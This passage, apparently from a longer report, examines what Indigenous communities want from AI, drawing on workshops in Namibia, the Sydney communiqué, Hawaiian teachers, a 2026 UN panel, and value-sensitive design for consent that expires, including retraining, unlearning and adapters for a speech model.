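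In the third session, the team brought a virtual reality headset so that people could see something new instead of imagining it. The headset impressed them, and one participant called the researchers ghosts because they did things he had not expected of humans. The twelve participants wanted to use it to show their cattle and dances to other Himba villages and to people in Europe and the United States. One man wanted to travel virtually to see how people farm elsewhere. A woman warned that new techniques would have to respect local taboos.

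Epupa is larger, attracts tourists, and has a school and mobile internet. Nine women and seven men talked there for three hours. One of the oldest women in the village said that her knowledge would die with her and that young people resisted the old practices. A younger woman replied that she had heard of these practices but never seen them. Another young participant suggested combining old and new, with "a small taste of the old" for the elders' sake.

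When the researchers proposed a herding drone, one participant asked how a goat herded by a robot could still be a Himba goat. The elder said that children should look after the goats, because that is how they learn the tradition. However, she welcomed a rain-making machine and told the researchers to bring it immediately, before any other technology. The researchers then suggested glasses that would show people in traditional dress whatever they were wearing, but nobody had anything to add.

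Muashekele and colleagues concluded that their prompts had produced no speculative ideas. They attributed this mainly to limited exposure to technology. A participant in Otjisa had already given them the same explanation, saying that people there did not watch television, so their new ideas came from what they saw and knew. The researchers recommend showing communities more technology and tying speculation more closely to practical design.

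Limited exposure explains the response in Otjisa better than the one in Epupa, where people understood the herding drone well enough to reject it for a reason. The drought may explain as much as limited exposure does. Someone who needs rain has good reason to ask whether a rain machine exists before discussing what else it might do. The villagers had also worked with university researchers on real projects for years, so they could reasonably take a suggestion as an offer. The elder's request for the machine shows the risk of using fictional prompts with people in need, who may be left waiting for something that nobody intends to build.

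### The same conversations in spiralling time

Eschrich and colleagues take their alternative to the cone from the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte. In what Whyte calls spiralling time, people live alongside both their past and future relatives, and events may repeat, reverse or happen out of rhythm. People can ask how their ancestors or descendants would interpret the present and what they would recommend. Whyte points out that the ancestors of today's Indigenous peoples would have seen the present, with its severe loss of collective power, as dystopian science fiction. He does not reject linear planning, but he no longer treats it as the main way of thinking about time.

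Speculative design would then be a way to hold conversations between generations. A facilitator in Otjisa might ask what a great-grandmother who had gathered honey there would think of the drone, and what a great-grandchild would wish the village had decided. The exercise's value would depend on how it represented these relatives rather than on how likely or attractive the imagined future was.

Eschrich and colleagues suggest that the argument between old and young at the Namibian session in Epupa could count as successful speculation, since people of different ages were discussing what should pass from one generation to the next. A designer who wanted new possibilities to place in the cone would see it as a digression. The wish for wildlife and honey in Otjisa could likewise be read as advice from the past about how to live there. The rejection of the herding drone would also count as a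 result, because the elder judged the machine by what children would no longer learn. An engineer could use that judgement, since it rules out one product and gives the reason.

This reading is attractive but partly unfair to the original study by Muashekele and colleagues, who did not treat the sessions as a plain failure. They called the participants' re-evaluation of their own values a desirable outcome and proposed using speculative design as a space for negotiation and reflection.

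The idea of spiralling time also fits the ovaHimba imperfectly. Whyte describes imagined exchanges with the dead and the unborn, but the people arguing in Epupa were all alive. Participants in Otjisa said they do not communicate directly with their ancestors about the future and rely on the intestines instead. A future that approaches from behind isn't obviously a spiral either. A facilitator who started from spiralling time could miss these details as easily as one who started from the cone.

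The cone does not explain everything that went wrong either. It can include a future of wildlife and honey, because a preferable future can be improbable. The researchers dropped that idea because nobody developed it and because they were looking for technology. They set the lodge aside only because it was not technology. A different theory of time would not have helped if the facilitators had kept the same brief.

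Eschrich and colleagues did not run any sessions, so their proposal is still a sketch. Someone could test it by holding both kinds of session in one community and asking participants which better expressed what they wanted. The three authors also state that they are not Indigenous. They write that even if many Indigenous cultures share the concept of spiralling time, it does not follow that design theory should or could absorb it. They ask the workshop for which they wrote the paper how far non-Indigenous scholars may build on Indigenous thought.

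### Trying a card game

*In search of alternative futures*, about a game designed with a San community in southern Africa, argues that mainstream methods steer people towards a narrow set of futures shaped by the prevailing worldview. On this account, the problem lies in the methods rather than in the participants' limited exposure.

MuAshekele, Kandjengo and colleagues (2025, *In Search of Alternatives*) drew on both explanations when they worked in Donkerbos, a Namibian community of about 200 Juǀʼhoansi-speaking San people. The residents live on a farm under a national resettlement programme and can no longer hunt and move about as they once did. Future walks and "what if" questions produced only a few ideas, such as a flying vulture that would carry people and a robot that would teach San culture.

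The researchers therefore made a card game. Pairs of players randomly combined cards showing Indigenous culture, contemporary resources and emerging technologies, and invented something from them. One invention was a digital fire storyteller, which would preserve the community's stories and the custom of telling them around a fire. Some players struggled to understand the technologies and asked for video demonstrations. They also wanted to be able to play without the researchers.

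Twenty-seven people then helped redesign the game as a phone app. They first looked at prototypes by university students, which showed the village with its goats, livestock enclosures and surrounding fence. The participants wanted these left out of the app because they were part of the life that others had imposed on them. They drew a kudu, a wild antelope, which would open a page about the traditional uses of each part of the animal. The students had chosen the wrong picture, but it worked well as a prompt because it gave people something to correct.

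Shorty Kandjengo, the community's interim chief, proposed replacing the cattle with wild animals, and the other participants fully agreed. He was also the facilitator and one of the paper's authors. A group discussion can't show whether the others agreed because he was right or because he was the chief. Private interviews might, although a community that makes its decisions collectively could object to them.

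One participant suggested sending a drone ahead to find animals to hunt. MuAshekele and colleagues worry that this could damage the tradition it was meant to support, since San hunters rely on reading tracks and the wind. The game may encourage such ideas. Because its purpose is to combine culture with technology, players have little chance to say that a practice should involve no machines, as the elder in Epupa said of herding.

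### How often Indigenous groups take part

Studies like these are rare. Barnett and colleagues searched the library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computing research, and found 59 full papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. AI was the main subject of 21 of them. Among the papers that aimed to help marginalised people imagine the future, they counted two with Indigenous communities: the ovaHimba study and one among Imazighen in rural Morocco, which used storyboards so that people who could not read could take part.

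Two is probably an undercount, because the search covered one library, relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, and left out short papers. It seems to have missed a five-page 2016 paper on speculative design and Indigenous nation-building in Australia, which both Muashekele and Eschrich cite. But even if the review missed several more, Indigenous groups would appear in fewer than one in ten of these papers.

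Barnett and colleagues also sorted the papers by how much power the participants had:

| Level | What participants could do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank or comment on scenarios | 21 |
| Include | Alter options that researchers had created | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create scenarios, without equal power | 17 |
| Own | Co-design everything and have authority over the outcome | 5 |

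The other three papers involved no participants. Barnett and colleagues put the ovaHimba study in the highest category, along with Harrington and Dillahunt's work with young Black adults. This is generous to the ovaHimba study, because the villagers did not choose the subject, and the researchers set aside the villagers' proposal for a lodge and came up with the clouds and drones themselves. However, the villagers had the power to reject the researchers' ideas and used it.

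Communities can get more control by setting the agenda. Rising Voices' *Who decides if and how AI is used?* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop in Chiapas, Mexico, where fifteen Mayan-language digital activists discussed AI and autonomy. The facilitators, who included a Zapotec and a Mayan researcher, worked from priorities set at an earlier forum on AI and languages. The discussion covered how communities could make informed decisions about AI, so it did not have to start from a system someone else had proposed.

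It also matters who controls the interpretation, as the two readings of the Epupa conversation show. Kandjengo has analysed data from Donkerbos with university researchers, according to AIAS, an institute for advanced studies at Aarhus University in Denmark. This gives someone who lives there a say in what the community's conversations mean.

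## What do communities ask for when they are asked?

In Otjisa and Epupa, researchers asked people about the future, hoping the answers would lead to wishes about technology. Other groups have said more directly what they want from AI, in a declaration, a survey of teachers in Hawaiʻi and dozens of statements at the United Nations. Some of their requests are close to things an engineer could build. Many concern laws, money and land, and some people want engineers to stop building.

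### Australia in 2035

The Sydney communiqué of March 2025 is a long list of what its authors hope will be true of AI in 2035. Barrowcliffe and colleagues neither rank the demands nor record who disagreed with which. The demands fall into five kinds, and some are much nearer to a specification than others:

| Kind of demand | Example | How near to a specification |
|---|---|---|
| Rights over data | Consent covers one stated purpose, and the people must renew it after a set time | Near, because software can check a purpose and a date |
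| Indigenous leadership | Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people sit on every AI governance group and can set agendas | An auditor could check it, but it concerns institutions rather than software |
| Protocols as rules | AI systems encode rules about authority, attribution and permission | Near only once a community has stated its rules |
| Language and Country | AI helps people pass on languages and kinship, and manage land, water and fire | Far, because it is an aim with no stated measure |
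| Data centres | Sustainable design and carbon offsets make up for the harm to Country | Partly there, because carbon has a unit and harm to Country has none |

The demands about data are the most specific. The group wants laws and industry standards that require verified datasets, with attribution, protocols and permission embedded in them. A developer could write a program that rejects any recording without these labels. But much of the material that language models are trained on comes from the web without such labels, and a filter can't reject Indigenous data that it can't identify. The group's definition of Indigenous data makes this harder because it includes data about resources, environments and non-human kin, which might extend to a satellite image of a river.

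The group also wants AI systems to recognise that Australia has hundreds of different Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Countries, cultures and languages. Barrowcliffe's complaint about image generators suggests a test for this. A system could pass by checking whose art a user means before it generates an "Aboriginal art work". This would not be enough, since the user might name a people whose artists have not given permission.

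The group asks for less on data centres than several speakers did at the United Nations sixteen months later. It does not ask to limit how many are built or to veto where they go. It leaves water for later debate, although carbon offsets would not restore a river that a data centre had drained. It also defers mining, racial profiling and AI agents.

Much of the communiqué has little to do with AI design. The group wants broadband in remote areas, data literacy lessons in schools, scholarships, and fair pay for cultural expertise. Software could not make up for Australia's lack of a treaty with its First Peoples, which Barrowcliffe told Ham weakens their ability to assert rights over their own data.

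Caring for Country becomes a more exact aim when it is tied to a particular job. Dennis Fay, a firefighter who co-wrote the communiqué, founded Salty Monkeys, an Indigenous-owned enterprise in the Torres Strait. According to Ham, it uses AI and drones to map beaches and decide where to send teams of young people to collect discarded fishing nets. An engineer could measure how accurately the maps show where the nets are.

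The group tells Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people who do not support AI that staying out could widen the digital gap and take away their chance to shape the tools. It then proposes a "coalition of the willing", made up of those who believe that AI can and should help their people to thrive. Barrowcliffe and colleagues do not give the objectors' reasons, and the coalition has no obvious place for the objectors.

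### Teachers in Hawaiian-language schools

Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*, asked narrower questions of people with an immediate problem. Hawaiʻi required all its schools to teach computer science from 2025. It also requires every subject to include Hawaiian language, culture and history, and 22 public schools have Kaiapuni programmes, which teach mainly in Hawaiian. The researchers surveyed 15 educators at schools with these programmes and interviewed four. Fourteen of those surveyed said it was very or extremely challenging to find culturally relevant computer science materials in Hawaiian. One teacher said she and her colleagues had needed about six weeks to build a set of Hawaiian-based lessons.

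In the survey, the educators ranked possible features of an AI tool for immersion teaching. Easy creation of culturally relevant lesson plans and high-quality Hawaiian language support were consistently in the top three, followed closely by knowledge of particular places and an easy interface. Twelve of the 15 educators said they would use a tool designed for Hawaiian immersion, and the other three were unsure.

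The interviews give more detail about what "culturally relevant" would mean. A technology educator got better results by asking a chatbot to answer "from an Indigenous Hawaiian epistemology", but thought it strange to have to ask, since a request for a lesson in Hawaiian should produce a Hawaiian approach by default. A teacher in rural Maui mostly uses stories about the school's town because his students respond best to those. He gets them from his wife, who grew up there. A tool that covered only famous Hawaiian legends would be of limited use to him. Several educators also wanted to see where a tool's information came from, and one worried that chatbots answer even when their confidence is low.

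A librarian explained how Hawaiian ideas of authorship differ from Western ones. Western practice usually credits the person who wrote an idea down. A moʻolelo (a story or legend) may have one writer, but its authorship also includes the place it came from and the people who have passed it on. A database could represent this by replacing the single author field with a chain of people and places. This would be harder to do in a language model, because training blends many texts together and ordinarily keeps no record of what the model learned from each one.

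One respondent feared that AI would misinterpret Hawaiian culture and then become "some kind of authority over it". Improving the tool might not remove this fear. The librarian hoped that a reliable AI could explain cultural context to teachers who lack it, so that they would not have to burden their Hawaiian colleagues. But teachers who no longer need to ask a colleague or an elder may come to treat the machine as the authority. To prevent this, a designer might have the tool refer teachers to a person for some questions, though this would take up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

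Fifteen people are too few to represent Hawaiian educators, and not all of them were Native Hawaiian. Four had never used AI. One wrote that he was "scared" of it, then told the interviewers a few weeks later that he had heard good things and was ready to try it. The survey also included a question about a tool that did not exist yet, and it's easy to be willing to use a tool when you can imagine that it suits you perfectly. Mhasakar and colleagues plan to design such tools with the schools, which should show whether educators are still willing to use them.

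### Control and connection

Psychologists have asked, more abstractly, what kind of relationship people want with AI. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*. They started from a distinction between an independent view of the self, in which people see themselves as separate from their surroundings and act on them, and an interdependent view, in which people see themselves as connected to their surroundings and adjust to them. They expected the independent view to go with wanting to control AI, and the interdependent view with wanting to connect with it.

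In a pilot study, people chose among seven pictures in which arrows of different sizes linked a person and the environment. A score of 7 meant the person should strongly influence the environment, and 1 meant the reverse. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese respondents 3.62.

The main survey covered 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read a short description of one future AI, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered animals. They rated how important it was to control this AI and to feel connected to it. They then made nine choices between an AI with less capacity to influence people and one with more, such as an AI with feelings, autonomy or a need for care.

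| | European American | African American | Chinese | Variation that group explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preferred capacity to influence (1 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The last column shows the share of the variation in individual answers that is associated with group membership. That share is small for control. Chinese respondents wanted both control and connection, rating each well above the midpoint. The groups disagreed far more about what AI should be like. An AI with feelings and emotions appealed to 82 per cent of the Chinese respondents, 44 per cent of the African Americans and 24 per cent of the European Americans. The gap between the two American groups also shows that being "Western" predicts little here.

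Culture may not explain all of this. The Chinese respondents were younger, more often male and higher on their country's income scale. About a third of the Chinese recruits failed attention checks, compared with a tenth of the European Americans. Ge and colleagues found that the differences remained after they adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, and when they included the people who had failed the checks. They could not adjust for language, though, and a word such as "connection" may suggest something different in Chinese. They also acknowledge that people's stated preferences may not predict how they use real products.

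Ge and colleagues suggest experimenting with AIs that have "needs", to make the relationship more mutual. In their survey, 59 per cent of Chinese respondents preferred an AI that also needs care from people. But a company could exploit those needs to make customers feel guilty about leaving. The paper cites the Indigenous essay on making kin with machines as a related view. For Kite, however, kinship with a machine brings duties to the stones and mines its materials come from, and a survey question about feeling connected does not cover those duties.

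### Newer answers from Africa, Asia and Latin America

A much larger study followed in December 2025, described in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*. The company invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by Claude. In one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part in 70 languages.

Most people in every country were positive about AI, according to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*. Respondents in sub-Saharan Africa, Central Asia and South Asia were the least likely to raise concerns and the most likely to describe AI as an equaliser. heise's *AI Use* also reports more optimism in South America than in Europe. An entrepreneur in Cameroon described using AI to reach a professional level in cybersecurity, design, marketing and project management at once. Another, in Uganda, thought AI might be his only way to compete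 without being based in the United States or Britain.

Both entrepreneurs wanted to compete on equal terms, and neither was asking for an AI with local values. A designer who gave them a culturally distinctive but weaker model would have misunderstood them. Still, the interviews are poor evidence of what Africans or Asians in general want. IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic Claude Users Reveal AI Hallucinations as their Top Concern* notes that almost half the respondents lived in North America or Western Europe, and only several hundred in Central Asia. In the same article, Divy Thakkar, a researcher at Anthropic's rival Google DeepMind, warns of selection bias and says that a human interviewer would take time to build trust. Everyone interviewed already had a Claude account, so the study could not reach people who refuse to use AI or have no internet.

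*Chadian environmental activist Hindou Oumarou* (Obara, 2026) is an interview with Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, a Mbororo activist who leads the Association for Indigenous Women and Peoples of Chad. She wants African governments to invest in community-controlled AI and in models of African languages and cultures, designed for local needs rather than external markets. She also wants them to require environmental and social impact assessments for AI infrastructure and to make Indigenous peoples formal participants in governing it. In her view, current policy rests on a Western, human-centred idea of risk that neglects the natural world.

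Indigenous communities that already use AI often do so for practical purposes. Grist's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous land protection, UN experts warn* describes herders in Chad who combine their own maps with satellite data and predictive AI to anticipate droughts and secure their migration routes. In the Brazilian state of Acre, Indigenous agroforestry agents use AI to fight deforestation. One of them, Siã Shanenawa, says people are safer when they can detect intruders who cut timber, hunt or light fires. Software can do this without being designed around any particular view of the forest. Who can see the results matters more, because a map that protects a herding route could also show outsiders where the herds will be.

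### Geneva, July 2026

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the Human Rights Council, held a panel on AI in Geneva on 14 July 2026. It had already discussed AI in its 2025 study of the right to data. Six invited speakers opened the panel, and governments and Indigenous organisations followed with short statements, several of which the chair had to cut off. Speech recognition software produced the UN transcript, which is not an official record, so some names and figures in it may be wrong.

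Jamie Williams, of the Miami Nation of Indiana, spoke for the Society of Native Nations. Williams had once believed that AI could help the tribe rebuild its language and culture, but no longer did. Williams said that the Miami people came out of the St Joseph River and that several data centres now stand along it. According to Williams, no available technology can power AI without poisoning water and drying out rivers.

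The International Indian Treaty Council supported a moratorium on new data centres until people can address the dangers to health, land and territory. It objected to a centre that Meta and the government of Alberta are planning near Edmonton without the consent of the affected treaty nations. The Council expects this centre to use more than 7 billion litres of water a year. That figure needs checking, because it is about a tenth of what all data centres in the United States consumed directly in 2023, according to an estimate in Grist's *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands*. The Council also said that reports had linked data centres to miscarriages and rare cancers, but it gave no details, and a link alone would not prove that data centres were the cause.

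Other Indigenous nations have chosen to build data centres. Grist reports that the Woodland Cree First Nation, also in Alberta, holds a 51 per cent stake in a planned 650-megawatt data centre that will draw on an idle power plant. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians have passed moratoriums on them. In Brazil, the Anacé people filed a complaint against a $10 billion data centre for TikTok, saying that the project had violated their right to consultation. These communities take different positions on data centres, but all of them assume that the people of a place should decide what is built there.

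Williams's claim about power and water is too broad if it covers every use of AI, because a tribe could train a small speech or translation model on a few of its own computers. Matthew Rantanen, a Cree descendant who works on technology for the National Congress of American Indians, thinks that to fit Indigenous priorities, the industry needs renewable energy and other ways of cooling its machines. But a language project that starts from a large commercial model depends on the data centres that Williams opposes. To answer the objection, its designers would have to establish where the computing takes place and where the power and water come from. They could include this in a specification, though Williams might still refuse.

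Many other speakers saw value in AI for languages and education, provided that Indigenous peoples controlled it. Maren Storslett, of the Sámi Parliament in Norway, called AI a vital tool where few people have expertise in a language, but said that data centres were putting pressure on Sámi territory. A speaker for the Inuit Circumpolar Council described a translation tool that a Greenlandic news outlet had trained on its own articles. A Batwa organisation from Burundi hoped for teaching software that would respect Batwa culture and reach isolated villages. The Implementation Project, which attended the session to support tribal nations, likewise reported hope for languages and concern about consent and data centres.

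Speakers differed over whether models should learn more about their peoples or less. The Kimberley Aboriginal Women's Council objected that AI copies and sells sacred symbols. A Tsimane speaker from Bolivia, whose community lacks basic infrastructure, said that companies profit from Indigenous languages without consent. But a representative of the Mong people complained that AI systems leave them out or confuse them with others, and asked for help correcting this. Veps people from north-west Russia wanted more digital dictionaries and machine translation. Both wishes make sense, since training data can leave a people out or include them on terms they didn't set. However, correcting a model usually means giving its makers more material, and the community may lose control of that material.

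The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* (2026) is a statement on what consent would require. Alexyss McClellan-Ufugusuku, an Uchinaanchu speaker from the Ryukyu Islands, told the session that clicking a box cannot count as free, prior and informed consent, because the knowledge is collective. This rules out the usual design, in which one user accepts the terms for a recording that may contain a whole community's songs, but leaves open how a company would recognise a valid collective decision. Another delegation warned that somebody might use AI to fabricate such a decision. It also asked which sacred protocols would apply to an artificial elder, a question that would also arise for the holographic aunties of the Hawaiʻi workshop.

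The group Action for Human Rights made the most specific proposal, asking for an Indigenous council with a veto over public-sector AI contracts, and for binding impact assessments with published plans and deadlines. Anne Dennis, of the New South Wales Aboriginal Land Council, showed that some promises are easy to check. An Australian diplomat had told the panel that morning about a new national institute for AI safety. Dennis's delegation looked it up during the session and could find no Indigenous researchers or projects there.

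### Whether, or only how?

Fayda Dumarpa of the Philippine human rights commission, speaking for a global alliance of such bodies, told the panel that the question was not whether to use AI in relation to Indigenous peoples but how to govern it, who controls it and whose values it reflects. The Australian diplomat and some Indigenous speakers took similar positions. Noelani Arista, the Hawaiian historian who had proposed treating AI as something that nourishes people, asked instead, "Do we or anyone else on the planet have a right to refusal?" According to the United Nations transcript, no other panellist replied to this in their closing remarks.

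Dumarpa's position is hard to reconcile with free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which her alliance supports. A people that can only discuss how a project will go ahead has not been free to consent to it. In her defence, AI will reach communities through hospitals, schools and police forces whatever they decide, and those who refuse to discuss it may have less influence over how these institutions use it. It therefore matters what is being refused, because a people can keep its recordings from a developer or its land from a data centre if the law backs it, but can't easily refuse a welfare office's software.

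Arista did not reject AI altogether, and runs a programme at McGill University where students have made a Swampy Cree digital dictionary with elders. But Arista said many language projects have few fluent speakers or knowledge experts in charge. Colonial laws kept many Hawaiians from learning their own language. If outsiders build a Hawaiian language model, those Hawaiians will be in "a strange backseat position" behind a machine that seems fluent. The Hawaiian teacher who feared that AI would become an authority over the culture had much the same worry.

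### How far the answers agree

The Indigenous statements agree most about control. Both those who want language AI and those who want a moratorium insist that a people should decide before others use its knowledge or land. Many also want money, internet access and training, which matter a great deal to people hoping to use a model, though little to its designers. The two large surveys can't show whether other people share the demand for collective control, because participants answered as individuals, about an ideal product in one survey and about their own hopes and experiences in interviews for the other.

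People disagree even about "data sovereignty". Arista told the panel that people on the multinational Indigenous projects where she had heard the term hardly agreed on what it means or how to put it into practice. Two groups could sign the same declaration, yet one might want software for sharing recordings under a licence while the other wants recordings kept off computers entirely.

Small groups can still provide useful evidence. The librarian's account of authorship would be useful to a database designer even if no other teacher had mentioned it. Williams's change of mind is enough to show that a tribe's early support for a language project may not last. Neither example shows how many people agree with the librarian or Williams. For that, how each exercise found its participants matters more than its size. The people in Sydney had come to imagine futures with AI, and the teachers had agreed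 to answer questions about it. Anthropic's study was about two thousand times as large as the Sydney meeting, but its participants had all chosen to use AI. People who want nothing to do with the technology are likely to be missing from all three. The Geneva panel heard more opposition, but only from organisations that could get a representative to the meeting.

A random survey would give a better estimate of opinion, but it could not establish consent. A people consents through its own institutions, and a majority of survey respondents can't consent on its behalf. Storslett speaks as an elected member of the Sámi Parliament, and her authority to do so does not depend on her being a typical Sámi person.

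## How does a value become a technical requirement?

The Sydney communiqué demands that consent to use Indigenous data end unless the people renew it, which software could check. It also calls for AI governance to embed relationality, but suggests no test for that. Value-sensitive design, the practice of taking human values into account throughout the making of a technology, has a method for turning values into requirements, but the method works much better for consent than for relationality.

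### The values hierarchy

In 2013, the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel set out a method for turning values into design requirements. Delft Design for Values (2018) describes it as a systematic way for engineers to make a value specific. The engineers draw a diagram with three layers. The top layer contains values, such as safety or animal welfare. The middle layer contains norms, which are rules about what to do or avoid for the sake of those values. The bottom layer contains design requirements, which are properties that a tester can look for in the finished product.

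Van de Poel gives the example of housing for chickens. Someone who values the welfare of hens might adopt the norm that every hen needs room to move, and then require a certain floor area per hen. Van de Poel calls this process specification. Slides on the method from KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, distinguish it from conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general. A philosopher could work out what animal welfare means without practical knowledge of farming, but specifying it for a henhouse requires knowledge of hens, buildings and farmers.

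Each item in the diagram is there for the sake of the one above it. The floor area gives the hens room to move, which is for the sake of their welfare. If an engineer can't say what a requirement is for, the product may not need it.

Designers make choices when they turn a value into norms and norms into technical requirements. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, guidance from a European project on digital farming, starts from the value of autonomy. One of its norms is to avoid steering users' decisions in a particular direction, and one of its requirements is to always show users their options. The guidance notes that the relationship between the layers "is not deductive", which means that accepting a value doesn't commit someone to a particular requirement. Someone can value autonomy without knowing whether to show three options or thirty, and a very long list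 might leave users less able to choose. Similarly, the norm "room to move" doesn't imply a number of square centimetres, so two competent designers could pick different numbers without either making a logical error.

Some choices are still better than others. Following a norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together should be enough to respond to it properly. A henhouse with plenty of floor space but nowhere to lay eggs might not meet the second condition. The diagram is mainly useful for recording these choices so that other people can dispute them.

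### Consent that runs out

Barrowcliffe and colleagues demand "active reconsent", which this example applies using invented numbers. A community lends a developer 10,000 recordings of its language for a speech recognition model, with consent for three years. The developer trains the model in year two. At the end of year three, the community renews its consent for 8,500 recordings but not for the other 1,500 (15 per cent).

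The value at the top of the diagram is the people's authority over their own knowledge. Three norms and their requirements might follow:

| Norm | What the consent record stores | What a filter checks before training |
|---|---|---|
| Those with authority over a recording must agree to its use | Authority: who decided, and by what right | Someone with that authority has said yes |
| The use must stay within what they agreed to | Purpose: speech recognition for the community's schools | The planned model has this purpose |
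| Agreement ends unless they renew it | Expiry: three years after the decision | The date has not passed |

The filter is a short program that checks the recordings before each training run and leaves out any that fail. Someone could test it by adding a recording with an expired date and seeing whether the filter excludes it.

Each row involves choices that the value doesn't settle. Authority over a song might lie with the singer, the singer's family or a council. Limiting the purpose to "the community's schools" would rule out a version for the local clinic, which people might welcome, while "language technology" would allow products they had never imagined. Shorter terms give the community more chances to withdraw but also more work. If a committee spent five minutes on each of the 10,000 recordings, a renewal would take 833 hours, or about twenty weeks of full-time work. The committee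 could instead renew the whole collection with a single vote in an evening, but then it could not hold back the 1,500.

The word "active" means that silence counts as a no. This protects the community from a developer who would benefit from unanswered letters, but the community could also lose its speech model because a committee failed to meet.

Consent is harder to enforce once a model has been trained. In year two, the filter correctly lets all 10,000 recordings through because every consent is still valid. At the end of year three, the developer can delete the 1,500 files whose consent has expired and keep them out of future training, but the model has already learned from them. Training repeatedly adjusts the same numbers in response to every recording, so there is no separate part of the model to delete for those 1,500 files.

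Whether the developer now breaks the third norm depends on what counts as use. The developer could argue that it used the recordings only during training, with consent. The community could reply that the developer uses them whenever the model runs. The value higher up the diagram favours the community's reading. If the time limit is meant to preserve the people's authority, it achieves little when a developer can train a permanent model the day before it expires. The communiqué also favours this reading, since it ties consent to the purpose of a model over its whole life cycle.

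The most thorough remedy is to train a new model on the 8,500 recordings and withdraw the old one. The new model has never processed the other 1,500, so nobody has to prove that their influence has been removed. Retraining might take a few hours or days if the developer had only fine-tuned an existing speech model on the recordings, but it could cost millions of dollars if the recordings had gone into the original training of a large commercial model. The new model might also perform worse, especially if the 1,500 included most of the older speakers.

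Machine unlearning techniques change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain examples. A developer could train the model further to do badly on the 1,500 recordings while keeping its performance on the rest of the data steady. For a large model, this usually takes much less computation than retraining, but the result is hard to check. It should be compared with a model retrained without the recordings, but unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining. Testers can look for signs in the model's behaviour that a recording was in its training data, but some influence may remain even if they find none. Later training can also sometimes restore what the model seemed to have lost. The community would therefore have to rely heavily on the developer's assurance that the recordings no longer influence the model.

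The developer has to plan a removable module before year two. The developer leaves a general speech model unchanged and stores everything learned from the community's recordings in a small separate set of numbers, often called an adapter, which runs alongside it. Deleting the adapter leaves the general model exactly as it was before. However, if one adapter covers the whole collection, deleting it would also delete what it learned from the 8,500 recordings, and the developer would have to train a new one. Separate adapters for each of 20 families would let one family leave without affecting the others, but each would learn from only about 500 recordings and would probably recognise speech less well.

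For this community, a single adapter that the developer retrains after each renewal looks like the best choice. Unlearning makes more sense as a stopgap for a large model that its makers never planned to revise. None of these methods can recall copies people have downloaded or transcripts the model has already produced. The developer could avoid some of the trouble by giving the model its own expiry date, matching that of the consent that expires first, so users would know from the start that the model might be withdrawn.

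### Where relationality stalls

Suppose the same developer puts relationality at the top of the diagram. A plausible norm is to maintain a relationship of give and take with the community. The requirements might include a quarterly report on how people are using the model and a share of the revenue for the community's language school. A tester could check both, but the developer could pass by automating the reports and payments and never speaking to anyone in the community again. The developer could add an annual visit, but a visit made to satisfy an auditor may do little for the relationship. No particular message, payment or visit completes a relationship in the way that a date can settle whether consent has lapsed.

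Placing relationality at the top of the diagram creates a further problem. A designer can want a product to promote welfare or autonomy, but relationality also concerns the designer, whose own duties to the community help make the system what it is. A specification normally describes only the product, so it leaves out those duties.

Borrowing a rule from another relationship can also go wrong. *Decolonizing Information Technology Design* (Chung, Shedlock and Corbett, 2024) describes how a researcher named Steen adapted the "honorable harvest", an ethic for gathering plants that the Potawatomi botanist Robin Wall Kimmerer has written about. Steen turned "Take only what you need" into a principle for collecting data. Another harvest rule, never to take more than half, is harder to transfer. It is presumably meant to leave enough plants for others and for regrowth, but copying a recording leaves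 the original intact, so a developer who copied exactly half of an archive would follow the rule without serving its purpose.

Some duties that come from relationships can nevertheless become requirements. Munn's *The five tests* (2023) applies to AI the tests that the Māori scholar Hirini Moko Mead devised for contentious new issues. One of them concerns tapu, a sacred or restricted state. A place where someone has drowned is tapu until a ceremony lifts the restriction. Munn suggests having Māori experts work out such conditions and storing them in a database or in labels attached to the data. A map app could then mark the place as restricted until a person with the right authority recorded the ceremony. Like consent, this restriction has a beginning and an end that someone has the authority to declare.

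Another of Mead's tests concerns mauri, or life force. Munn links it to the Mauri Model, a method first developed for assessing water quality. A community weights four spheres of life, and assessors score a project in each, from −2 for destroying mauri to +2 for enhancing it. In one case the weights were 40 per cent for the ecosystem, 30 for the hapū (subtribe), 20 for the community and 10 for the family. Suppose a data centre scores −1, +1, +1 and +2 in that order. The total is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = +0.3, so the project passes. If the weights were 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, the same scores would total −0.1 and the project would fail.

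Perhaps the community's weights should decide the matter, but adding up the scores assumes that a gain for a family can make up for damage to a river. Munn stresses that the two are closely connected in Māori thought, and a family that lives off the river could hardly treat them as separate.

A more modest option is to require a human judgement without trying to calculate it. *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* describes how Bowen and Hinze applied a Māori data framework to a New Zealand project that uses sensors to monitor people at work. Researchers and community members rate the users of the data as low, medium or high on matters such as relationship and responsibility. A specification could require a rating of at least "medium" from the community. An engineer could then check that the rating took place, and the community would keep the right to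 decide what a good relationship is.

### The seven guidelines from Hawaiʻi

The position paper that Lewis edited after the Hawaiʻi workshops contains seven guidelines for Indigenous-centred AI design. The last column below applies them to the invented speech model.

| Guideline | What designers should do | What an engineer might do on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | Work with a specific community and help care for it, while connecting to the wider world | Test the model on local speakers before running a general benchmark |
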